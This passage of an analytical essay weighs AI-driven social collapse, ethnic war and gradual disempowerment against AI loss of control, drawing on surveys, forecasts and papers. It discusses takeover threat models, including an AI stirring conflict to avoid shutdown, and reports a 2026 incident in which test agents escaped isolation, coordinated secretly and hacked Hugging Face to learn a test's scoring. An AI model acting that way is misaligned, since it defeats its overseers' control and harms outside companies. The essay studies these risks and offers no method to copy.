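Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing extinction or a permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a collapse in one sector or region could quickly become global, as it does in her 2040 scenario. She cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

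The pandemic supports only part of her reply. It showed how fast trouble can spread, but world output was back above its 2019 level in 2021, and German and American companies developed a vaccine together in under a year. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that interconnection alone doesn't prove a failure will spread, because spare capacity and alternative suppliers can stop it. They add that these safeguards may fail together if they rely on the same power supply or communications.

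Somalia is a useful test because its state collapsed in 1991, in a connected world, and it had no effective central government for about two decades. The economist Peter Leeson found in 2007 that 14 of 18 measures of development, including life expectancy, had improved since the last years of the dictatorship. This fits Kemp's view of collapse, but some of the improvement came from foreign aid and money sent by relatives abroad. Outside connections also did harm when Ethiopia invaded in 2006, and foreign aid did not prevent a famine that killed about 260,000 people between 2010 and 2012.

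Outside help also depends on other societies having resources to spare. When Covid-19 overwhelmed Indian hospitals in spring 2021, India held back vaccines that poorer countries had been counting on. After Rome fell, Western Europe could eventually relearn Greek science and philosophy because the Byzantine and Islamic worlds had preserved them, but if every region collapsed at once, no society would be left to preserve knowledge for the others.

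Kasirzadeh is therefore right that past recoveries are weaker evidence than they look. But she has given a reason to think a collapse could be global, and a global collapse could still be temporary. To show that it would be permanent, she would need to explain why survivors couldn't rebuild from what was left in their own region.

### Weapons and tyrants

Survivors would also inherit modern weapons. The collapse of the Soviet Union left about 30,000 nuclear warheads spread across four new countries, and no one used any of them in an attack. The United States helped pay to secure and dismantle them. In a worldwide collapse there might be no rich government to do that, and a local commander might use a warhead to defend a food store. Rodriguez's scattered groups would give some protection against this, because few of them would be worth attacking with a nuclear weapon.

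Order might also return under a tyrannical government. The movement that ended the genocide in Rwanda has ruled ever since, and its leader, Paul Kagame, officially won 99% of the vote in 2024. Rwandans now live much longer than they did before 1994, so a country can recover in most respects without becoming free.

A tyranny that followed a collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if it covered the world and never ended. A commenter in an online discussion, *Irrecoverable collapse*, asks why that would be more likely after a collapse than it is now, since a world government needs advanced technology and a highly organised society. This is a strong objection to the idea that a world tyranny would form immediately after a collapse, when local strongmen seem far more likely. It is less convincing for later stages of recovery. If one region rebuilt a century before the others and still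 had AI for surveillance and weapons, it might conquer them while they were too weak to resist.

Tyrannies that control only part of the world are easier to end than global ones. The Khmer Rouge took over Cambodia in 1975, after civil war had wrecked the country, and caused the deaths of about a fifth of its people. The army of neighbouring Vietnam drove them from power in 1979.

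## Can social breakdown lead to loss of control, or the reverse?

A country can recover from riots or an ethnic war, but the harm could become permanent if the conflict led someone to build or release an AI system that nobody could control. A system that had already escaped control might also set people against each other or wreck the services they depend on.

### Today's AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposes that AI is already an existential risk factor, as a war between great powers would be. The paper, written shortly before the release of ChatGPT, doesn't assume that anyone will build human-level AI. It aims to show that existing systems could make other dangers worse, and includes a diagram of seven kinds of causal path.

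| Path | How AI contributes | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Rival states compete to lead in AI | Unsafe development of advanced AI, and neglect of other dangers |
| Great-power war | AI raises tension between states | Use of nuclear or biological weapons |
| Malicious use | AI helps people design pathogens or aim disinformation | Engineered pandemics and public confusion |
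| Worse collective behaviour | Feeds and search results mislead or divide people | Political deadlock, and poor responses to pandemics and climate change |
| Lobbying | AI makes technology companies richer and more influential | Bad political decisions |
| Surveillance | AI lets governments watch everyone | A repressive regime that nobody can remove |
| Energy use | Training large models emits carbon dioxide | Climate change |

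Only the arms race leads directly to loss of control. A government or company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to skimp on safety, and might still be skimping when it builds a system too capable to contain. The other paths are less direct. Polarised voters may elect politicians who refuse to compromise, for example, and a deadlocked parliament can't pass laws against any danger, including AI. Emergencies also take up governments' attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a warning that Covid-19 could distract governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

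Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also use the diagram to compare AI's effects. Tension between states acts on five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance acts on only one, so they suggest that researchers pay more attention to tension between states. They rightly call such conclusions "speculative at best", since one strong link can matter more than five weak ones. The link from social media to polarisation may be the weakest. They present it as well documented, but the later experiments on Meta's users found no measurable effect over three months.

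The diagram doesn't include ethnic violence or mass unrest, but they could have similar effects, because fighting rebels distracts a government at least as much as fighting a virus does.

### How conflict could weaken safety

Laws on AI need a government with the time and authority to pass and enforce them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes disinformation as a risk factor because it undermines a society's ability to deal with catastrophes. Polarisation hasn't blocked action on AI as much as this might suggest, since opposition to data centres comes from both American parties. But unrest could also weaken a government's position against the companies it regulates. In 2021 Australia proposed to make online platforms pay for news. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount how Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search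 engine before the two sides reached an agreement. A government that relied on a company's AI to keep order would have even less leverage over that company.

Cooperation between states may be more fragile than domestic law. BlueDot Impact cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that large, rapid shifts in power often lead to war because a state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now. The fear of becoming weaker also makes it hard for states to agree to slow AI development, since each would have to trust the others not to continue in secret.

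Negotiations between states could fail even if AI diplomats conducted them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online essay, gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might compete to be the first to commit to a threat, or a state with a less sophisticated diplomat might refuse a complicated deal because it suspected a trick.

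Hostile states sometimes cooperate on dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they worked together to eradicate smallpox. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty had no inspections, so an agreement on AI would probably need them.

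War also gives armies a reason to let machines decide, because a commander who waits for a human to approve every action may lose to one who doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how armies could keep handing over decisions until military operations are too complex for people to oversee. It also suggests that enemies might share an interest in keeping humans in charge of each other's weapons, since a human officer may show compassion when a machine would pursue its objective.

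More simply, a state that fell apart could lose control of AI through theft. AI models would be harder to guard and count than the nuclear warheads the Soviet Union left behind, because a model is a set of files that a thief can copy. The thief would still need many chips to run a very capable model, which limits the danger.

Conflict might also matter after companies have deployed the dangerous systems. In the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world that depends on AI systems that seek influence but usually behave well. He thought an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people would be least able to recover from many systems failing together.

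All of these routes require conflict or breakdown to reach a country that can build or run very capable AI. The civil war in Sudan makes little difference to how carefully a company in California trains its models. Social breakdown would increase the risk of losing control most if control is possible but takes a lot of care. If nobody can control a superhuman system, it hardly matters whether regulators are distracted, and if control is easy, even a careless company may manage it.

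### Could an AI system set people against each other?

In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), the computer Skynet fires American missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Serious writers have proposed less dramatic versions of this scenario. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might stir up conflict to avoid being switched off, since people would find it harder to do so while fighting each other.

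In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the skills that could help a machine take over, by letting it recruit supporters and persuade governments to serve its goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that small groups of European invaders had conquered large societies with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, and that an AI system might do the same. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Most of the army that defeated the Aztecs two years later came from peoples who already hated them, such as the Tlaxcalans.

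This precedent is better evidence than a film, but it is only an analogy. Cortés exploited a division that existed before he arrived, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. He could also offer his allies the defeat of an old enemy.

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a more detailed story, *AI 2027*, in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China give their AI systems more and more factories and weapons because each country fears the other. The systems secretly cooperate and eventually kill nearly everyone. The rivalry exists from the start, so the AI systems don't need to create it. The authors based parts of the story on trends in computing, but the takeover is conjecture.

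The persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems could have the skill to incite one group against another, but no system is known to have done so for its own purposes. Grok's claims about South Africa followed an instruction someone gave it.

An AI system would also have good reasons not to start a war. It would need electricity and spare parts, which for now come from power stations and factories run by people. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could harm the system as much as regulation could. People might also unite against the system if they found out it was inciting conflict, although they fought over masks and vaccines during Covid-19 despite facing a common threat.

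The system would therefore have to keep the economy intact while preventing governments from agreeing to shut it down. Lobbying, or winning the sympathy of people who think AI deserves rights, seems better suited to this than ethnic war. Stoking an ethnic war would make sense only if the system had goals well beyond its assigned task, enough influence to worsen a conflict without anyone noticing its role, and a way to survive the war.

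Loss of control could also cause a breakdown without any such plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes how companies and armies that use AI could work so fast that others need more AI to keep up. Eventually, people couldn't remove it from markets and infrastructure without risking collapse. The paper compares this to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. People who realised that they had lost control might then have to choose between accepting it and destroying their own livelihoods. In Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web", even the best ending involves people destroying their own livelihoods.

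This argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on AI being hostile, but it does depend on people having lost the ability to manage without AI. When criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, the service shut down its systems nationwide and staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating emergencies, and full recovery took months. Hospitals that had replaced most of their doctors and nurses with AI would have had far fewer staff to treat patients while the systems were down.

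### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a third possibility, between a breakdown and a takeover, in the conference paper *Position*. They call it gradual disempowerment and think it could permanently end human influence over society. People currently influence large institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because companies, governments and armies can't function without them. If AI does the work instead, an institution can ignore people's wishes and still prosper.

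People who earn no wages would have less say over what companies produce. AI would write more of the stories and arguments that shape what people want. Ideas that made a group unable to work or feed itself used to put that group at a disadvantage, but this check would disappear if machines did the work. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour would have less reason to represent them, as Drago and Laine also argue.

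Each loss could make the others worse. Companies that own the AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Voters who had come to see human decisions as slow and unreliable might then choose to hand more of them to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect everyone to lose influence eventually, including the politicians and company directors nominally in charge.

This differs from societal collapse because institutions would still work, perhaps better than before, and from the familiar takeover scenario because no machine has to rebel. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as close to loss of control, since people could no longer influence outcomes, but argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the test is whether people can take their influence back. We routinely let others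 decide things for us, which is harmless as long as we can change the rules or replace the decision-makers. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

Revolt is one such means, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would work. As Jedlička summarises their view, security forces enhanced by AI would hold off a revolution. They also fear that AI's influence over culture would make it harder for people to organise. Past rulers often fell because their armed forces stopped obeying orders that automated forces might have followed. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff in 1989. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the armed forces waiting in the city did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

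Jedlička's objection that people fight back applies here too, because they could do so long before this point. He cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Protests against AI are still small, but Jedlička thinks the ideas behind them could spread much faster than the harm that provokes the protests.

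The outcome would then depend on timing. Strikes are most powerful while employers still need workers, but at that stage the harm may seem too small to be worth a strike. For gradual disempowerment to happen quietly, AI would have to replace workers, police and soldiers before enough people felt the loss. If they felt it sooner, they might win concessions, or start a civil war and lose it.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He agrees that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own them. Even if the systems did earn wages, companies could push those wages down by quickly making more systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads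 of AI companies would lose power while they had truthful AI systems to warn them and were few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers had solved technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

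Defenders of the theory reply that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British tax officials collect money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison is good, but it also counts against the idea of a quiet decline, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. If humans lost influence in a similar way, social breakdown might come before disempowerment or help to cause it.

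Davidson describes a version he finds more convincing. Around 20 AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell systems that flatter their users. People who profit from handing decisions to AI adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the view that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals. Those who object use less AI and so fall behind. This version would happen only if strong competition and widespread self-deception lasted for years, even as the harm became easier to see.

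### Unrest as a brake

Unrest could also make a takeover less likely by slowing or stopping the development of AI. Advanced AI depends on a long supply chain with few alternative suppliers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. Social breakdown in any of a few places could stop new chips from reaching data centres, although chips already installed would keep running as long as they had power.

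Protest can slow a technology without social breakdown. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built the station. Nuclear power stalled in many countries partly because of protest and partly because reactors were expensive. AI may be harder to stop this way, since a company that can't build a data centre in one place can often build it elsewhere.

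Governments may also protect the projects they care about most. During China's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, universities stopped regular admissions for years and Red Guards attacked scientists, but China still tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Similarly, unrest might close a chatbot company while a military AI project continued in secret, with fewer outsiders to check its safety.

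Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI capable of a takeover, and a 10% chance that people lose control of it if it is built. The overall risk is 8%. If unrest lowers the chance that it is built to 60%, the overall risk falls to 6%. But if unrest also makes the builders more careless, and the chance of losing control rises above about 13%, the overall risk is higher than it was without unrest. Unrest therefore reduces the risk only if it slows the builders more than it distracts the people who work on safety.

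A worldwide collapse would stop AI development more reliably than a local one because it would affect almost all developers at once. But avoiding an AI takeover this way would mean accepting another catastrophe. The collapse might also only postpone the danger, since survivors who rebuilt an advanced economy could start building AI again.

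## Are these scenarios likelier or worse than loss of control?

Many people who study AI risk consider loss of control the greater danger. Their standard argument, roughly, is that companies train AI systems with examples and rewards instead of programming each decision, and nobody can yet look inside a trained system and confirm what goals it has learned. A system could therefore behave well in tests while pursuing something its makers never intended. A capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gain power, since money, computers and influence would help it reach that goal, and to avoid being shut down, since it could then achieve nothing. If such systems became better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, people might be unable to stop them. Companies and countries in a race may build them before anyone knows how to make them safe, and humanity could then lose control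 of its future or die out.

The table compares this danger with the social catastrophes, meaning ethnic war, mass unrest and societal collapse.

| | Social catastrophes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | People, who use AI or react to it | AI systems, against human intentions |
| Capability required | Today's AI is enough for propaganda and surveillance, but mass unemployment needs better systems | Systems that can outplan people, or replace most of them at work |
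| Speed | Days for a riot, months for a genocide, years or decades for a collapse | Perhaps days or months for a takeover, decades for gradual disempowerment |
| Warning signs | Hate speech, troop movements, unemployment, failing services | Deception in tests, unauthorised actions, resistance to shutdown |
| Historical precedent | Many genocides, civil wars and fallen states, though none mainly due to AI | No catastrophe, only small incidents and loose analogies such as Cortés |
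| Worst outcome | Worldwide collapse, perhaps with billions of deaths | Human extinction or permanent rule by AI |
| Reversibility | Survivors could probably rebuild | Probably none once the systems can resist correction |

Loss of control looks irreversible in the last row partly because people use another name for the cases they manage to reverse. If an AI system escaped and engineers shut it down a week later, most of us would call that an accident rather than a loss of control, but we call a riot by the same name whether or not it has ended.

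A more important difference may be that massacres give more warning than an AI takeover would. A government that plans a massacre has to move troops and recruit helpers, and outsiders can see much of this. An AI system capable of a takeover would have a reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, so a lack of warning signs would be less reassuring.

A fair comparison also has to exclude the ethnic violence that would happen without AI, since the risk of losing control to AI comes entirely from AI. Ethnic war is certainly likelier than an AI takeover in the next decade, but that doesn't mean AI adds more risk through ethnic war than through a takeover.

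### What experts expect by 2030

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part between September and November 2025, 214 completed all three rounds.

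For each of the 24 types of risk in Slattery and colleagues' repository, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks.

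| Risk | No new safeguards | Cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition to build AI | 16.6% | 7% |

AI with conflicting goals is the closest of these to loss of control, while the weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" includes both, since an AI system that is good at deception or weapons design could do damage under human orders or on its own. The survey doesn't show that any of the top four is likelier than the others. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. Each expert also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so some risks had 163 raters and others had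 34.

The percentages are easy to misread because the experts used a broad definition of catastrophe. It covered more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for one year, the loss would reach the threshold even if AI was making society better off overall. Another treated fraud losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they would add up to $100 billion by 2030. The experts also gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards, but that figure includes outcomes much less severe than riots bringing down a government.

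Some news reports omitted these distinctions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although an outcome could qualify without killing anyone. The experts gave at least a 10% chance to each of 18 separate risks, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall figure, but NDTV reported a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI.

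Ethnic conflict was not one of the 24 risks. The experts could have included it under toxic content or weapons, and the severity scale in Saeri and colleagues' paper lists "civil wars" as an example of catastrophic societal breakdown. But it classes up to a million deaths as merely "severe", so the Rwandan genocide would fall short of a catastrophe on deaths alone, while a much smaller civil war might qualify as societal breakdown. Few of the experts were likely to know first-hand the places where ethnic war is most common, since only two of the 211 who stated their region were from Africa and 79% were from Europe or North America.

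All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that worried them most, which makes the answers easier to compare. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). The top worries were mostly about what people would do with AI or what it would do to society. However, the experts were considering the years up to 2030, and a longer period might have changed the order, because a takeover may need systems that don't exist yet, while propaganda works with today's AI.

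Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they surveyed study AI risk and have no record of accurate predictions. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried.

### Forecasts of mass deaths

Estimates fall sharply when the threshold rises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive (about 830 million today) die within five years.

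The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100 if AI improves slowly. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the chances rise to 1% and 10%. The panels at MIT and the Forecasting Research Institute don't necessarily disagree, since a disaster could cost $100 billion or kill two million people without coming near 830 million deaths. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is more pessimistic than either panel. According to NDTV, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable.

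The institute's forecasts don't separate catastrophes that people would cause from those that AI systems would cause, and many forecasters may have had trouble doing so. Some wrote that AI was becoming so involved in everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. On this view, a nuclear war in 2070 would count as related to AI just because both armies used the technology. Others saw pandemics and nuclear war as large risks even without AI. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

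The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The institute doesn't list unrest or ethnic violence among the sources.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older project that the same institute ran from June to October 2022, asked about some of the same outcomes. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made predictions, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' figures were about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups therefore thought an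 AI catastrophe on this scale would probably leave survivors. They didn't necessarily expect wars rather than takeovers, because some people might survive a takeover too. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer to a direct comparison in a survey published in 2021. They asked researchers at organisations concerned with AI risk to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Three of the scenarios were versions of loss of control, and the others were war, misuse and "other". The median answers gave about 20% to war and misuse together, another 20% to "other", and the rest to loss of control. The researchers had little confidence in their answers, with a median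 rating of 2 on a seven-point scale.

This suggests that specialists in 2021 considered loss of control the most likely way for AI to ruin humanity's future permanently, but far from the only one. It doesn't cover catastrophes from which humanity would recover, which make up most of the social scenarios. Few surveys cover ethnic conflict, so there may be no direct comparison of its probability with that of loss of control.

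### Ratings of war and decay

The high share for "other" in Clarke and colleagues' survey led to a closer look at catastrophes that people would cause. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, rates scenarios in which human decisions about very advanced AI lead to disaster. It scores each scenario from 1 to 10 on how likely it is and on how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe, and summarises the results for three groups.

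War has high severity and moderate plausibility. In the example story, tension between the United States and China over Taiwan and advanced AI leads to an arms race in bioweapons and drone swarms, and then to a "60-Second War" worse than a nuclear war. Worldwide totalitarianism has moderate to high severity. Its plausibility is low because totalitarian states are rare.

"Decay" is the group closest to societal collapse. It includes unrest over lost jobs, the erosion of shared truth, and a chain of failures in connected AI systems that cuts tens of millions of people off from their money. Martin considers decay highly plausible but rates its severity as only low to moderate, since it has no obvious path to existential catastrophe. The exception is the spread of weapons that let small groups kill very large numbers of people.

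One of Martin's stories, "Hell on Earth", describes how ethnic or religious hatred might become permanent. In the story, AI makes radicalisation so effective that extremist ideologies beat all others and shape human values indefinitely. This would be far worse than an ordinary ethnic war. But hateful ideologies have often lost their influence after a defeat, as Nazism did in Germany, and Martin doesn't establish that AI propaganda would work better for extremists than for their opponents.

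Martin based the scores on "initial intuition and judgement" rather than rigorous analysis. Martin also leaves out AI takeovers, so the report's claim that war is the biggest threat applies only to threats that people would cause.

The American public seems to rank these dangers much as Martin does. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. Both groups rated existential risks, which include civilisational collapse, as much less likely but more damaging than economic or ethical harms such as a loss of privacy. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did.

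In the same study, voters who thought AI likely to cause geopolitical trouble or a financial meltdown also tended to think it likely to cause a catastrophe. The experts' ratings of these risks were less closely related. The voters' view is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, but their ratings could also mean that frightened people rate every risk highly. The experts may not be typical, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 people who had written machine-learning papers and only 120 took part.

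This study groups societal collapse with other existential risks, so we can't tell from the published comparison whether voters fear collapse more than loss of control.

### Precedents and incidents

The surveys agree so little that the evidence for each step matters more than any single percentage. We know that genocides, civil wars and collapses happen, how they usually start and roughly how many people they kill, but not how much AI adds to the risk. The best estimate of hate radio's effect in Rwanda is rough and disputed, and no study has traced an ethnic massacre to AI-generated propaganda.

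The uncertainty is greater for loss of control, because there has been no such catastrophe to study. Until recently the evidence came mainly from theory and from laboratory tests in which researchers set up situations to see whether an AI system would deceive them or avoid shutdown. Sceptics could reply that how a system behaves in a contrived situation is weak evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary one.

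That reply became weaker in July 2026, when AI agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and was supposed to keep them isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

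In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

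The attack supports several parts of the argument for loss of control. The agents got past limits their makers had set, worked together in large numbers and harmed an outside company, and OpenAI took a week to connect them to the attack. Their apparent motive for entering the company's computers was a test score, which fits the idea that a system may seek access and information as a step towards a quite different goal, even a trivial one.

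But the attack doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had any plan beyond the test. They were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do. An agent that books flights might be much less inclined to try it. OpenAI also identified its agents and moved to contain them, so this was at most a small and temporary loss of control. And hacking one company is much easier than defeating governments that have noticed the danger.

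The attack is also somewhat relevant to the social catastrophes, because hundreds of agents that can organise themselves could run a propaganda campaign with very few people involved. But the agents at Hugging Face had to deceive computers rather than persuade people, and we can't tell from METR's findings whether anyone would have believed them.

A failure like this can make a later catastrophe less likely if people learn from it. Some forecasters, in comments to the Forecasting Research Institute written before the attack, expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. But governments have had many such warnings about ethnic violence and have often failed to act on them.

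### Does talk of extinction distract from social harm?

In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics thought this drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. A Nature editorial the following month was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had criticized an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, arguing that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" distracted from exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

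The critics have a point that companies benefit from talk of AI catastrophe. A company that warns of its product's immense power is also advertising it, and discussing a distant danger is cheaper than hiring moderators who speak Burmese. But Myanmar is a poor example of such talk distracting from present harms. Meta ignored warnings about incitement there years before extinction from AI became a common topic, and it had ordinary commercial reasons for doing so.

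Others think permanent outcomes deserve priority over everything else. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that humanity's future could contain so many lives that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any other good deed. On this view, a war that kills ten million people matters mainly for its effect on the chance of a permanent catastrophe. Many people find this conclusion repugnant, and it depends on a contested view about how much we owe people who may never exist.

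The case for putting extinction first doesn't depend on counting future generations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing wars this century that kill ten million people, and a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion of us. On average, we would then expect one million deaths from the wars and 83 million from extinction. The wars would be the larger danger by this measure only if the chance of extinction were below about 0.012%.

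That still wouldn't mean all the money should go to preventing extinction, because some problems are easier to solve. If a programme could prevent a tenth of the expected war deaths, it would save 100,000 lives on average. If the same money reduced the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its current level, it would save 83,000. We have some idea how to make wars less likely, such as through mediation and peacekeeping, but nobody knows how much safer current research makes a future superhuman system. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts which safeguards would work, so their ranking of dangers isn't enough to decide how to spend money.

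Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe crowds out concern about AI's immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

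This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about politicians and funders, who have limited time and money. A member of parliament who spends a month on a bill about superhuman AI can't spend the same month on online incitement. The experiments also measured people's opinions after they read a few headlines, not after years of news coverage.

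Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest governments balance their efforts across all types of AI risk, because voters and experts worry about many of them. That would probably reassure the public, but we can't judge from widespread worry how large a danger is or whether a policy would reduce it. Balancing also makes most sense if the dangers are independent, but social breakdown could make loss of control more likely.

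### Who should watch for which danger?

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of separate monitoring bodies to watch for harms that accumulate. She proposes central oversight for sudden catastrophes from very advanced AI, because only a few companies can build such systems and a single failure could be fatal.

This division makes sense because the warning signs appear in different places. Signs that a model deceives its testers will first appear inside an AI company, where an outside inspector with enough access could look for them. An inspector in San Francisco would miss the signs of an approaching massacre, which appear in villages, barracks and local media. In the July attack, however, there was evidence both inside and outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the attack first, and OpenAI had the records of its agents' behaviour, so each had information the other needed. Any central body would also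 have to receive reports from outside the AI companies.

Governments have begun to intervene in the release of advanced AI, though not always out of concern about loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already available, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

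Controls on a model would do much less about the effects of job losses, because even a perfectly obedient chatbot could put a million people out of work. In the MIT survey, experts assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to governments and to the developers of general-purpose models. But one expert objected that nobody expects solar panel manufacturers to look after unemployed coal miners, and that the companies that replace call-centre workers with chatbots should be responsible for those workers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests competition policy and labour protections for problems caused by the structure of the economy.

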